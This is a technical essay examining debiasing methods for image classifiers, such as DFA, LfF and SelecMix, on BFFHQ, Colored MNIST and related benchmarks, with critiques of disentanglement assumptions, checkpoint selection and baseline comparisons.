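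Independent factors can be mixed into new independent factors, so that a change in any original factor changes all the new ones. For example, if two independent factors have standard normal distributions, their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and standard normal, but each depends on both originals. Either pair could have produced the same images, so the images alone don't determine which pair an algorithm should recover.

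The theorem does not strictly apply to DFA on BFFHQ, because DFA has a label for every image and the age classes and gender in BFFHQ are neither continuous nor independent. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one. They also point out that real images may have structure that a suitable method could exploit.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports experiments on more than 12,000 models, trained with six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to affect how well a model separated the factors more than the method did. Identifying the models that separated them well required labels for the true factors.

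Those methods try to make the codes for different factors independent, which causes further problems when the factors themselves are correlated, as foot length and body height are. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved that if a model assumes independent codes but the true factors are correlated, it can match the data distribution perfectly only if its codes are entangled. The proof requires a smooth, invertible map from the true factors to the codes. With independent codes for age and gender, for example, a face generator would produce young men as often as young women. BFFHQ contains hardly any young men, so such a generator would fit it badly. It would fit better with one code that runs from young woman to old man and another for departures from that line.

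They then measured the effect on artificial images, as part of a study of 4,260 models. In pictures of simple 3D scenes, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle and scored how hard the two were to separate. The score was 0.38 for the strongest correlation, 0.26 and 0.13 for weaker ones, and 0.08 when there was no correlation. On two other datasets, the strongest correlation raised the score much less, from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

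Labelling both factors in 100 images reduced the 0.38 to 0.17. This would be harder on BFFHQ, where only about one face in 200 is an exception, so a random 100 may include none. The correction also relied on linear regression, which can fail for categories without a natural order. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor worked better and often separated the factors perfectly, even though no pair broke the correlation. For faces, the nearest equivalent would be photographs of the same person at different ages, which BFFHQ does not provide.

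Even complete labels do not make independent vectors possible, as *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows. In BFFHQ, knowing either age or gender leaves only about 0.045 bits of uncertainty about the other, so the two attributes share about 0.955 bits of information. If z_i determines age and z_b determines gender, the two vectors must share at least that much. Making them independent would therefore destroy information about age, gender or both. The paper proposes conditional independence instead, which on BFFHQ could mean that z_b provides no further information about z_i once age is known.

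### Features in the wrong vector

DFA does not force its vectors to be independent, and its training does little to keep the attributes apart. On an aligned face, a beard predicts the label as well as wrinkles do, so either encoder can reduce its loss by detecting both. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues say that DFA "guarantees" disentanglement through the GCE loss with its weights, the blocked gradients and the swap. Of these, only the extra weight on the exceptions discourages E_i from detecting gender.

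In the earlier example of a swap, the young woman's z_i contributed 0.22 to the log-odds of "young", all of it from age, and her z_b contributed 0.63, all of it from gender. Suppose instead that 0.23 of the gender evidence has leaked into z_i, which leaves 0.40 in z_b:

| Input to C_i | Age in z_i | Gender in z_i | Gender in z_b | Total | Probability of "young" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young woman | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 70% |
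| Her z_i with an old man's z_b | 0.22 | 0.23 | −0.40 | 0.05 | 51% |
| Real old woman, before swapping | −0.22 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Real old woman, once C_i ignores z_b | −0.22 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.01 | 50% |

The recombined vector in the second row should represent a young man, but its z_i contains a female trace, while its z_b is male. Its label is "young", so the female trace is again paired with that label, as it is for nearly every woman in the training set. Shuffling z_b cannot break this link. Training may even strengthen the trace, because relying on it lowers the loss on almost all the vectors, swapped or not.

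Age can also leak into z_b. If E_b has learned to detect wrinkles, swapping pairs the young woman's z_i with the old man's z_b, which encodes wrinkles, while the label for C_i stays "young". C_i then learns to ignore wrinkles in z_b, which does no harm if E_i detects them too. But if z_b holds all the information about age and gender, C_i can only guess on swapped vectors, and its average loss on them cannot fall below ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The consequences are worse for a method that generates pictures, since it may add a wrinkled face labelled "young" to the training set.

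Large pretrained encoders also mix attributes. One common version of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, represents each picture by 512 numbers. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) used labelled faces to find the 100 numbers most useful for predicting each of age, gender and race, and the three lists overlapped heavily. Replacing the numbers for gender would therefore disturb information about age. The attributes could still be separable, because they could lie along different directions that combine the same numbers.

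*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested a frozen encoder on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars in which the background is one of two bias attributes. Changing the background moved an image about as far in the encoder's feature space as changing the class of car did. Pairs of images from different classes that had very similar features nearly always shared a bias attribute. The paper uses this pattern to find and remove the bias without naming it.

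Some evidence suggests that networks separate attributes on their own. Qiu and colleagues found that largely different sets of neurons represented the intrinsic and bias attributes in their experiments. However, their main datasets were built to keep the attributes apart, for instance by attaching a picture of a digit to a photograph of a car or truck. They acknowledge that features in real data may not be so separate.

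### When one attribute changes how the other looks

A grey beard is good evidence of age, but women rarely have one. Suppose E_i has learned to recognise old age from grey beards and receding hairlines, and DFA combines an old man's z_i with a young woman's z_b. The result has the right label, "old", but it represents a kind of face that will hardly ever appear in C_i's input, and it contains no information about how age looks in women. Perfect encoders would not solve this, because the missing information is not in the men's faces. It has to come from real photographs of old women or from an outside source, such as a generator trained on other photographs.

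C_i's formula, a·z_i + b·z_b + c, also cannot represent such interactions. A sign of age in z_i adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever gender z_b encodes. For that amount to depend on gender, C_i would need a term that multiplies the two vectors, such as z_iᵀMz_b, where M is a matrix of weights.

Corrupted CIFAR-10 may have the same problem. Heavy blur removes fine detail, so a vector that combines the feathers of a sharply photographed bird with the blur from another picture does not match any image the network could receive. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, a digit has the same shape in every colour.

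How much this matters for BFFHQ is unclear. One could test it by training an age classifier only on men and measuring how much worse it does on women, but Lee and colleagues did not report such a test.

### What the encoders learned on BFFHQ

Lee and colleagues did measure how well C_b, the biased half of DFA, predicted the bias attribute. Hwang and colleagues repeated the measurement for DFA, LfF and their own contrastive model, to which they added a linear classifier for the purpose:

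| Biased model | Measured by | Colored MNIST, 1% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | BFFHQ, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | Lee and colleagues | 98.07% | 74.16% | 49.00% |
| DFA | Hwang and colleagues | – | 72.30% | 46.20% |
| LfF | Hwang and colleagues | – | 73.01% | 51.07% |
| SelecMix | Hwang and colleagues | – | 93.39% | 59.13% |

Neither paper states which BFFHQ test images these figures use. Both use only bias-conflicting faces for their main BFFHQ results, and the figures make sense only if they did the same here. C_b predicts "young" or "old", so scoring it on gender means counting "young" as female and "old" as male. On a balanced test set, C_b would get nearly all the aligned faces right, which alone would give it almost 50%. A total of 49% would then mean that it got the gender of almost every conflicting face wrong, and therefore the age right. That is not believable, because C_i,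 the debiased classifier, reached only 57.40% on age in the same comparison.

On purely conflicting faces, every answer is right about either age or gender but not both, so an accuracy of 49% on gender equals 51% on age. A model that relied on gender alone would score 100% on gender and 0% on age. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training scored 56.87% on age and therefore about 43% on gender. C_b was thus only 6 points more biased than a network that nobody had tried to bias, and its accuracy on age was only about 6 points below that of C_i, which means DFA's two halves had hardly specialised.

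This does not prove that z_b lacks gender information. If z_b contained equally strong evidence about age and gender, C_b's predictions would also split evenly on faces where the two conflict. Testing this would require training new classifiers to predict gender from z_b alone and from z_i alone.

Lee and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the vectors are separate. They trained a decoder to turn combined vectors back into faces, and in their examples gender changed with z_b and age changed with z_i. However, they highlight the faces with the clearest change in age, and the pictures do not rule out that each vector also contains some of the other attribute.

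They also found that swapping z_b barely changed the accuracy of C_i on BFFHQ (57.40% before, 58.40% after). This shows only that C_i makes little use of z_b, because its accuracy would be just as stable if it relied on gender information that had leaked into z_i. On Colored MNIST, where the attributes are clearly better separated, swapping lowered the accuracy of C_i from 76.08% to 71.40%.

BFFHQ has 96 exceptions from which a model can learn that the label means age rather than gender, so identifying the intended attribute is not the obstacle here. Lee and colleagues concede that DFA does not fully separate the two, and they attribute this to the scarcity of exceptions and the complexity of such correlated attributes. They suggest that full separation may require modules designed by hand for particular types of bias, but DFA would then lose the advantage of working without advance knowledge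 of the bias.

### How much partial separation helps

Partial separation can still be useful. In the example with leaked gender evidence, swapping lowered the probability of the wrong answer for the old woman from 60% to 50%.

SelecMix provides the best evidence for this. Its auxiliary model reached only 59.13% on gender, but SelecMix still got most of the gain on BFFHQ that it got with the true bias labels. It needs only a rough measure of which faces are similar, since each mixed image keeps the label of a real face.

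The evidence is weaker for DFA, because some of the gain from swapping may have come from training C_i to ignore z_b. In Hwang and colleagues' runs on BFFHQ, DFA scored 4 points below LfF, which does not try to separate the attributes.

Träuble and colleagues found that a model that had mixed object size and viewing angle in two codes could still reconstruct combinations of the two that had never appeared in training. The codes for these new combinations extended the regular pattern of the familiar ones. An entangled representation may therefore contain enough structure to handle unseen combinations, though these were simple rendered shapes whose attributes varied smoothly.

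### Pointing the network at intrinsic features

In *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes*, Park, Chung and Choo (2024) tried to show the network directly where the intrinsic features are by comparing each training image with a probable exception from the same class. A young woman and a young man share their youth but not their gender, so the features common to both images should be the intrinsic ones.

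Like BiasEnsemble, they look for the exceptions among the images that most of several biased models misclassify. They then train another biased model, track its loss on each of these images and drop those whose loss falls below its level early in training, since these probably fit the bias. On BFFHQ with a 1% conflict ratio, the final collection kept half of the real exceptions and only 0.46% of the aligned faces. Aligned faces still made up roughly half of the collection because they are so much more common in the dataset.

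The debiased network turns each image into a grid of feature vectors. For the vector at position n, the method finds the most similar vector in the partner image, at position m, and computes a weight:

$$\text{weight}_n = \max\left(c_n \left(\frac{2E'_m}{E'_m + E_n}\right)^{\tau},\; 1\right)$$

Here c_n measures the similarity of the two vectors and is at most 1. E_n and E'_m measure how much each position contributes to the correct answer in its own image, and τ controls the strength of the effect. If c_n is 0.9, E'_m is 0.8, E_n is 0.2 and τ is 1, the weight is 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44. The method multiplies the vector by this weight because the feature matters for the exception but the network makes little use of it in the aligned image. A guidance loss then pulls the network's own features towards the strengthened ones.

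Weighting each location's feature vector suits photographs in which the two attributes appear in different places. In Waterbirds, the weights highlighted wings and beaks instead of forest or water. But a patch of cheek shows both age and gender, so multiplying its whole vector by 1.44 strengthens both. Park and colleagues show heat maps for Waterbirds and for BAR, a dataset of human actions, but none for faces.

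On BFFHQ with 1% exceptions, the full method reached 77.56% conflict accuracy, compared with 75.08% for LfF with BiasEnsemble, which the method builds on, and 66.00% for DFA. Removing the guidance loss, which points the network to the intrinsic features, lowered accuracy to 76.92%. That difference of 0.64 points is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. Accuracy fell more, by 2.72 points, without the loss that trains the network on the probable exceptions. Most of the improvement on faces therefore seems to come from finding and using the exceptions.

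### When the bias attribute is not easier to learn

LfF, DFA, BiaSwap and SelecMix assume that a network learns the bias attribute before the intrinsic one. Nam and colleagues call a bias *malignant* if it lowers accuracy on unbiased test images and *benign* if it does not. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting examples, the bias cut accuracy from 80.00% to 22.72% when the object was the label and the type of corruption was the bias attribute. When they swapped the two attributes, accuracy fell only from 99.62% to 98.34%. In this benign case, the losses on aligned and conflicting examples were almost indistinguishable throughout training, so they could not be used to identify the conflicting examples.

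Whether a bias is malignant depends on how strongly the bias attribute correlates with the label, as well as on how easy the attribute is to learn. In experiments with coloured digits, *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) found that accuracy fell to 10% when 99.9% of the images fitted the correlation between colour and digit, but that networks still learned the digits when the correlation was weaker. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves for a simplified model that the network learns the bias attribute faster than the intrinsic one early in training if the bias attribute is both frequent and the stronger signal.

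Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when a network learns the two attributes together. Their examples are strings of +1s and −1s. The label depends on some positions in the string and the bias attribute on others, and the two agree in 90% of examples. In one version, the bias attribute is the product of the values at four positions, and the label is the product of the values at ten. Products of more values are much harder to learn, so the network learned the bias attribute long before the label, and JTT could find the examples where the two disagree.

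In the other version, the network could learn each attribute gradually, and it learned both at the same time. JTT's error set then matched the real exceptions poorly. The number of examples in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, stayed below 0.5. Upsampling the error set did not improve worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the popular benchmarks favour these methods because the bias attributes in those benchmarks are much simpler than the labels.

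Recombination can do harm if the intrinsic attribute is the easier one to learn. Suppose the task is to name a digit's colour, and most red digits are zeros and most blue ones are sevens. The auxiliary model will learn colour, which is the intrinsic attribute here. DFA may then combine a red zero's z_i with a blue seven's z_b and keep the label "red". If E_i has also learned colour, the label is still correct for z_i and C_i can ignore z_b. If E_i has specialised in shape, the swap trains C_i to predict "red" for every zero. An image translator that changes the easy attribute would turn the zero blue but keep the label "red", which would then be wrong. *ZIN* uses a dataset of this kind, with colour as the intrinsic attribute and shape as the spurious one, to demonstrate its impossibility result on LfF and other methods.

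More exceptions can also undermine the assumption, because the auxiliary model then learns more about the intrinsic attribute. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, Hwang and colleagues found that DFA's biased model identified the type of corruption with 79.03% accuracy when there were 0.5% exceptions, but only 52.01% when there were 5%. The accuracy of their own contrastive model fell less, from 95.45% to 87.28%. In Park and colleagues' runs on BFFHQ with 5% exceptions, both LfF (79.80%) and DFA (80.68%) scored below ordinary training (82.88%).

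The losses were larger on UTKFace, the other face dataset on which Hwang and colleagues tested SelecMix. These are average accuracies on unbiased test sets:

| Label | Bias attribute | ERM | LfF | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | age | 74.09% | 67.93% | 70.34% |
| Age | gender | 92.00% | 84.90% | 84.23% |
| Race | gender | 77.73% | 70.72% | 70.56% |
| Gender | race | 88.68% | 77.79% | 82.03% |

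LfF lost between 6 and 11 points and DFA between 4 and 8. A plausible explanation is that the easy-to-learn assumption failed, at least where ordinary training already reached about 90% and so cannot have relied much on the bias attribute. But Hwang and colleagues kept the baselines' default settings, which may not have suited the new dataset.

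## How the methods were tuned and compared with reweighting, 2021 to 2026

DFA has no default settings that a developer could carry over to a new dataset such as UTKFace. It needs three loss weights, a time to start swapping, a learning rate and a factor by which to lower that rate every 10,000 iterations. Lee and colleagues kept only the starting time the same on all three benchmarks. They changed the loss weights, the learning rate (from 0.01 on Colored MNIST to 0.0001 on BFFHQ) and the factor (from 0.5 to 0.1).

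On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the settings even change with the conflict ratio. The weights α and β are 5 at ratios of 1% and 2%, but 1 at 0.5% and 5%. The learning rate is 0.0005 at 0.5% and 0.001 at the other ratios. The paper doesn't explain why the weights rise and then fall as the ratio increases, and they look as if they were chosen by trial and error. The weights may hardly matter, since the Adam optimiser largely cancels their effect, but the learning rate does. A developer without bias labels doesn't know the conflict ratio, so a table of recommended settings for each ratio would be of limited use.

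Trying every combination of three values for each of the six settings would take 729 training runs, and to score them the developer would need images that reveal the bias. Lee and colleagues do not explain how they chose their values.

SelecMix needs less tuning. Hwang and colleagues used the same loss weights and contrastive settings on all three benchmarks and at every ratio. But they trained the auxiliary model with Adam on digits and objects, and used a different optimiser with a learning rate of 0.4 on BFFHQ. For UTKFace they also changed the loss weights and used only same-label pairs.

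*Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (2023) calls such settings critical for methods that work without bias labels, and criticises Nam and colleagues for not analysing theirs. Its own method trains auxiliary models only on images that pass a confidence threshold, which can be set too low or too high. If the threshold is near 0, the exceptions also pass, the auxiliary models learn them, and the method fails to identify them. If it is near 1, the harder aligned images don't pass, and the method wrongly treats them as exceptions.

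### LfF and DFA in two papers

Hwang and colleagues ran LfF and DFA again for their SelecMix paper. The scores below are conflict accuracies for BFFHQ and average accuracies for the other two datasets:

| Dataset | Conflict ratio | LfF, DFA paper | LfF, SelecMix paper | DFA, DFA paper | DFA, SelecMix paper | DFA's lead, DFA paper | DFA's lead, SelecMix paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 52.50% | 63.86% | 65.22% | 67.37% | +12.7 | +3.5 |
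| Colored MNIST | 1% | 61.89% | 78.64% | 81.73% | 80.20% | +19.8 | +1.6 |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 71.03% | 84.95% | 84.79% | 85.61% | +13.8 | +0.7 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 80.57% | 89.42% | 89.66% | 89.86% | +9.1 | +0.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 28.57% | 29.36% | 29.95% | 30.04% | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 33.07% | 33.50% | 36.49% | 33.80% | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 39.91% | 40.65% | 41.78% | 42.10% | +1.9 | +1.5 |
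| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 50.27% | 50.95% | 51.13% | 49.23% | +0.9 | −1.7 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 62.20% | 65.60% | 63.87% | 61.60% | +1.7 | −4.0 |

DFA's large lead on Colored MNIST, which was the best evidence for swapping features, almost disappears. Nearly all of the change comes from LfF, which gained 9 to 17 points. DFA changed by about 2 points at most, and ordinary training by less.

The higher LfF scores are probably correct. At the 0.5% ratio, Nam and colleagues reported 63.39% for LfF, their own method, and Kim and colleagues reported 61.61% for it, so the 52.50% in the DFA paper is the outlier. Ordinary training scored between 32% and 36% in all four papers, which suggests that their versions of the dataset were about equally hard. Hwang and colleagues also had no incentive to inflate LfF's score, since a higher score makes SelecMix look less impressive.

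This also changes how to read DFA's ablation. With two encoders and no swapping, DFA scored 74.03% at the 1% ratio, 12 points above the LfF score in the same paper. But Nam and colleagues reported 74.01% for plain LfF at that ratio, so the two-encoder network may have added nothing on digits, and the gap may only reflect an LfF score that was too low.

EnD uses the true bias labels, yet it did no better than ordinary training in most of the DFA paper's tests. It too improved in the rerun, from 49.50% to 73.83% on Colored MNIST at 1%, so at least two of the paper's baselines seem to have been run with poor settings.

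On BFFHQ, the order of LfF and DFA reverses between papers, probably because something systematic differed between the experiments. Chance does not explain the reversal well, because the gap in each paper is nearly three times its standard error. With only three runs per method, though, this is weaker evidence than the same gap would be with more runs.

It is unknown what differed between the two papers. Lee and colleagues list their settings for DFA but not for LfF. Hwang and colleagues say they used the baselines' default settings but do not list them. The papers also name different corruptions for Corrupted CIFAR-10 (snow, fog and JPEG artefacts in one, several kinds of blur and noise in the other), although Hwang and colleagues cite the DFA code as the source of the dataset.

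Reported scores for other methods vary just as much on BFFHQ at the 0.5% ratio. Hwang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of settings for Just Train Twice and reached 58.40%, while *Diffusing DeBias* reported 62.20% for the same method. An and colleagues got 52.67% from DFA, 11 points below its original score. A lead of two or three points in one paper is therefore very weak evidence that one method is better than another.

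### Copied baselines

Many papers do not rerun their baselines. Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, took their baseline results from an earlier paper, including LfF's 61.89% on Colored MNIST, which was by then four years old.

Copying also introduces new errors. The table in Asaad and colleagues gives LfF a score of 84.79% on Colored MNIST at 5%, but Lee and colleagues reported 80.57%. The 84.79% is their score for DFA at 2%. The score for ordinary training on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 1% changed from 25.82% to 28.52%, apparently because someone swapped two digits. These errors may already have been in the paper that Asaad and colleagues copied from.

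*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) also takes baseline scores from the original papers wherever possible, citing fairness. This has some merit, because a method's inventors have the strongest incentive to tune it. But such scores are comparable only if the network, the data and the rule for choosing the final model are the same.

### Which checkpoint counts

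A network changes throughout training, so researchers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, and have to decide which one to report. The usual choice in machine learning is the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a validation set that resembles the training data. On a biased dataset, that rule almost ignores the bias. With 1% exceptions, validation accuracy is

$$0.99 \times \text{aligned accuracy} + 0.01 \times \text{conflict accuracy}$$

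so a gain of 30 points in conflict accuracy counts for no more than a loss of 0.3 points in aligned accuracy.

Hwang and colleagues instead reported the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, which they call "oracle" selection. They say earlier work, including the LfF and DFA papers, used the same protocol, and they justify it by the lack of unbiased validation sets in most benchmarks. Oracle selection uses the test set, whose builders sorted it by bias attribute, to choose the model, and a developer could not do this in practice.

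Oracle selection also favors checkpoints that score well by chance. At 60% accuracy on 1,000 faces, a score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points from chance alone. If the errors of 20 equally good checkpoints were independent, the best score would be nearly 3 points too high on average. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same errors, so the real inflation should be smaller, but DFA's original lead on BFFHQ was only 1.7 points.

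The same cause may explain an odd result in the DFA paper. In a separate analysis, Lee and colleagues used models trained roughly to convergence, and DFA scored 57.40% on BFFHQ instead of 63.87%. That is only slightly above the 56.87% they reported for ordinary training.

Seo and colleagues, who developed BiasEdit, measured how much the choice of checkpoint matters. They trained older methods and chose checkpoints first by accuracy on a random fifth of the training set, then by conflict accuracy on the test set. With the first rule, DFA's conflict accuracy on Colored MNIST with 1% exceptions was 25.17%, below the 37.84% of ordinary training. With the second rule, DFA's was 72.48%.

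That is a difference of 47 points from the same training runs. Ordinary training gained less than 3 points from the switch to oracle selection, SelecMix about 5 and LfF about 21. Oracle selection therefore raises some scores more than others, and it favours methods whose bias fluctuates during training.

### Reversing a bias

Seo and colleagues also removed every exception from the training sets. They added two datasets to the comparison. Waterbirds is familiar, and Dogs & Cats has species as the label and the brightness of the fur as the bias attribute, so that the cats in training are dark and the dogs are light. Each cell gives conflict accuracy and then aligned accuracy, in per cent:

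| Method | BFFHQ, chosen by validation | BFFHQ, chosen by test conflict accuracy | Dogs & Cats, chosen by validation | Dogs & Cats, chosen by test conflict accuracy | Waterbirds, chosen by validation | Waterbirds, chosen by test conflict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 38.0 / 99.3 | 44.0 / 97.0 | 20.0 / 97.3 | 25.8 / 93.5 | 21.7 / 95.1 | 34.2 / 93.7 |
| LfF | 39.5 / 97.9 | 46.8 / 67.9 | 30.4 / 83.5 | 54.4 / 59.8 | 39.9 / 83.5 | 71.6 / 63.6 |
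| LfF with BiasEnsemble | 34.2 / 90.5 | 49.5 / 67.3 | 40.1 / 71.6 | 74.9 / 39.0 | 63.1 / 48.4 | 75.0 / 38.2 |
| DFA | 35.1 / 98.0 | 44.5 / 91.7 | 23.8 / 91.2 | 46.0 / 73.4 | 38.0 / 90.5 | 72.4 / 51.7 |
| SelecMix | 39.2 / 92.2 | 57.5 / 62.7 | 32.4 / 72.3 | 81.0 / 29.0 | 54.7 / 84.2 | 83.7 / 27.9 |
| BiasAdv | 40.7 / 99.1 | 48.5 / 87.8 | 15.4 / 95.1 | 25.9 / 88.3 | 23.6 / 94.0 | 39.1 / 90.1 |

On Colored MNIST, all six methods had conflict accuracy below 3% when the checkpoint was selected by validation accuracy, and below 10% when it was selected using the test set.

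On Dogs & Cats, selecting the SelecMix model by conflict accuracy on the test set raises that accuracy from 32.38% to 80.98% but lowers accuracy on aligned images (dark cats and light dogs) from 72.30% to 29.03%. Reporting only conflict accuracy would hide this drop.

Two simple sums make clear what has happened. Assume that half of the images in each test group are dogs, and write accuracies as fractions:

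$$\text{effect of species} = \text{aligned} + \text{conflict} - 1$$

$$\text{effect of fur} = \text{aligned} - \text{conflict}$$

The species effect is how much the chance of answering "dog" rises when a dog replaces a cat whose fur is equally bright. The fur effect is how much that chance rises when light fur replaces dark fur on the same species. A perfect classifier has a species effect of 1 and a fur effect of 0, and these values are reversed for a classifier that uses only fur brightness.

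At the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, SelecMix has a species effect of 0.05 and a fur effect of 0.40. At the one with the best conflict accuracy, the species effect is 0.10 and the fur effect is −0.52. The classifier there still relies on fur about five times as much as on species, but in the opposite direction, so it now tends to predict "dog" for dark fur. Ordinary training has a species effect of 0.17 at its own best-validation checkpoint, so it learned more about what separates dogs from cats than SelecMix did at either checkpoint.

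SelecMix may reverse the bias because of how it selects images. Without real exceptions, the dog that most resembles a dark cat is the darkest of the light dogs, and the method keeps blending that dog into its training images with the label "dog". Seo and colleagues do not test this explanation. Adding real exceptions does not solve the problem. With 5% exceptions, the checkpoint with the best accuracy on conflicting images scored 89.40% on them and 21.51% on aligned images.

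Choosing a checkpoint by test conflict accuracy also undermines any claim to have trained without exceptions. Even though the training set contains none, the choice of checkpoint depends entirely on labelled exceptions in the test set.

On BFFHQ, Seo and colleagues' results are discouraging even when the training set does contain exceptions. These are averages of conflict and aligned accuracy:

| Method | 1% exceptions, chosen by validation | 1% exceptions, chosen by test conflict accuracy | 5% exceptions, chosen by validation | 5% exceptions, chosen by test conflict accuracy |
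|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.85% | 78.78% | 88.02% | 89.79% |
| LfF | 73.10% | 71.36% | 81.18% | 80.82% |
| DFA | 72.46% | 75.61% | 83.76% | 83.26% |
| SelecMix | 71.36% | 69.27% | 74.56% | 72.12% |
| BiasAdv | 75.70% | 77.10% | 82.73% | 85.43% |

Ordinary training has the highest average in every column. These methods lost more on young women and old men than they gained on old women and young men.

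Seo and colleagues, who propose a rival method, used one learning rate per dataset for every method, so some of the baselines could probably do better. Their rates on Colored MNIST and BFFHQ match those Lee and colleagues chose for DFA, though. A fairer rule would choose the checkpoint by the average of aligned and conflict accuracy on a separate validation set, but that requires bias labels.

### Plain resampling

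Baselines differ in how much they depend on bias labels, and comparisons often blur the difference:

| Method | Bias labels used to train the network | Bias labels used to choose settings or checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | none, unless the developer tunes it for the weakest group |
| Reweighting, resampling, group DRO | every training image | usually a validation set |
| Last-layer retraining | a small set with balanced groups | usually the same set or part of it |
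| Just Train Twice | none | a validation set |
| LfF, DFA, SelecMix | none | the test set, under oracle selection |

Idrissi and colleagues made the case for simple data balancing in 2022, in a paper whose title claims that it achieves competitive worst-group accuracy. Asaad and colleagues tested their resampling method, which draws equally from every combination of label and bias attribute, on the usual three benchmarks. Colored MNIST allows the cleanest comparison with recombination, because the papers all used small networks of a similar kind without pretraining:

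| Conflict ratio | DFA, original | DFA, rerun | SelecMix with bias labels | Resampling with bias labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 65.22% | 67.37% | 70.57% | 77.68% |
| 1% | 81.73% | 80.20% | 83.38% | 84.36% |
| 2% | 84.79% | 85.61% | 87.22% | 88.15% |
| 5% | 89.66% | 89.86% | 90.23% | 91.98% |

Resampling does best at every ratio. Its lead is largest where exceptions are scarcest, although recombination should help most there. DFA's lack of bias labels could explain why it does worse, but SelecMix used the same labels as resampling in this comparison.

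The 84.36% at the 1% ratio is also 17 points above the 67.19% that Lee and colleagues got from oversampling known exceptions. They took the 67.19% as evidence that a few exceptions are not enough, however often they are repeated in training. This low result also made both DFA and SelecMix look better than simple oversampling.

Regularisation is a likely reason for the difference. Asaad and colleagues used an L2 penalty of 0.01, while Lee and colleagues' training settings include no penalty. Without one, reweighted or resampled networks tend to memorise their exceptions. The batches also differed. Lee and colleagues filled half of each batch with exceptions. Drawing equally from all 100 combinations of digit and colour raises that share to 90%, so that colour no longer predicts the digit. With only half, colour is still predictive: if zeros are usually red, about half of the red digits in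 a batch would be zeros.

Asaad and colleagues did not vary these factors separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The diversity experiment still shows that more distinct exceptions help, but no longer that resampling a few hundred of them must fail.

Resampling also scored well above DFA on the other two benchmarks, reaching 50.08% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 1% and 69.80% on BFFHQ. Those comparisons are unfair because Asaad and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while DFA's scores come from the original DFA paper.

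### Going past balance

The method that Asaad and colleagues propose, GERNE, extends resampling. At each step it computes the gradient on a batch with the natural share of exceptions and on a batch with more of them, and then moves further in the direction from the first gradient to the second. For two classes, this has the same average effect as training on batches in which the share of exceptions is

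$$s + c\,(b+1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - s\right)$$

Here s is their natural share, c sets how far the second batch moves towards balance, and b sets how far the method extrapolates. In BFFHQ, s is 0.005. With c at one half and b at 1, the effective share is 50%, as in ordinary resampling. With b at 2, it is about 75%, so most "young" faces in the effective training data are male.

On the balanced tests of the other two datasets, tuning the extrapolation added 0.1 to 0.8 points to resampling. On BFFHQ, where the test contains only conflicting faces, it added 7.3 points and brought the score to 77.10%. A slight reversal of the gender bias would also raise this score. Asaad and colleagues don't report accuracy on aligned faces, so the improvement could be real or could come from the choice of test.

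### Retraining the last layer

A biased network may have learned the intrinsic attribute but give it too little weight. If so, retraining the whole network is unnecessary. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the encoder learned in ordinary training and fits only a new final layer, using a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.

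Asaad and colleagues reproduce results for DFR and other baselines from a benchmark of 2023, with worst-group accuracies for three levels of access to bias labels:

| Method | Waterbirds, labels in training and validation | Waterbirds, validation only | Waterbirds, no labels | CelebA, labels in training and validation | CelebA, validation only | CelebA, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 62.6% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
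| Resampling | 77.7% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% | 74.1% |
| Reweighting | 86.9% | 72.5% | – | 89.7% | 81.5% | – |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 89.0% | 78.5% | 68.3% |
| LISA (mixing) | 88.7% | 78.2% | 77.5% | 86.5% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| DFR | 91.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 90.4% | 86.3% | 73.7% |

DFR does best or nearly best in every column. Among the other methods, LISA blends images much as SelecMix does. It beats reweighting by about 2 points on Waterbirds when both have all the labels, but loses by about 3 on CelebA, so these results give little support for recombination.

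The columns are not fully comparable, because DFR trains on the validation set, while the other methods use it only to choose settings. The Waterbirds validation set has balanced groups within each class, so it provides much of the same information even without group labels. On CelebA, where the validation set is as biased as the training set, DFR scores more than 12 points lower without group labels.

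Group DRO's 78.6% on Waterbirds is also suspicious, since Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% with the same labels. They needed an unusually strong penalty or early stopping to do it, and the benchmark's tuning may not have found such settings.

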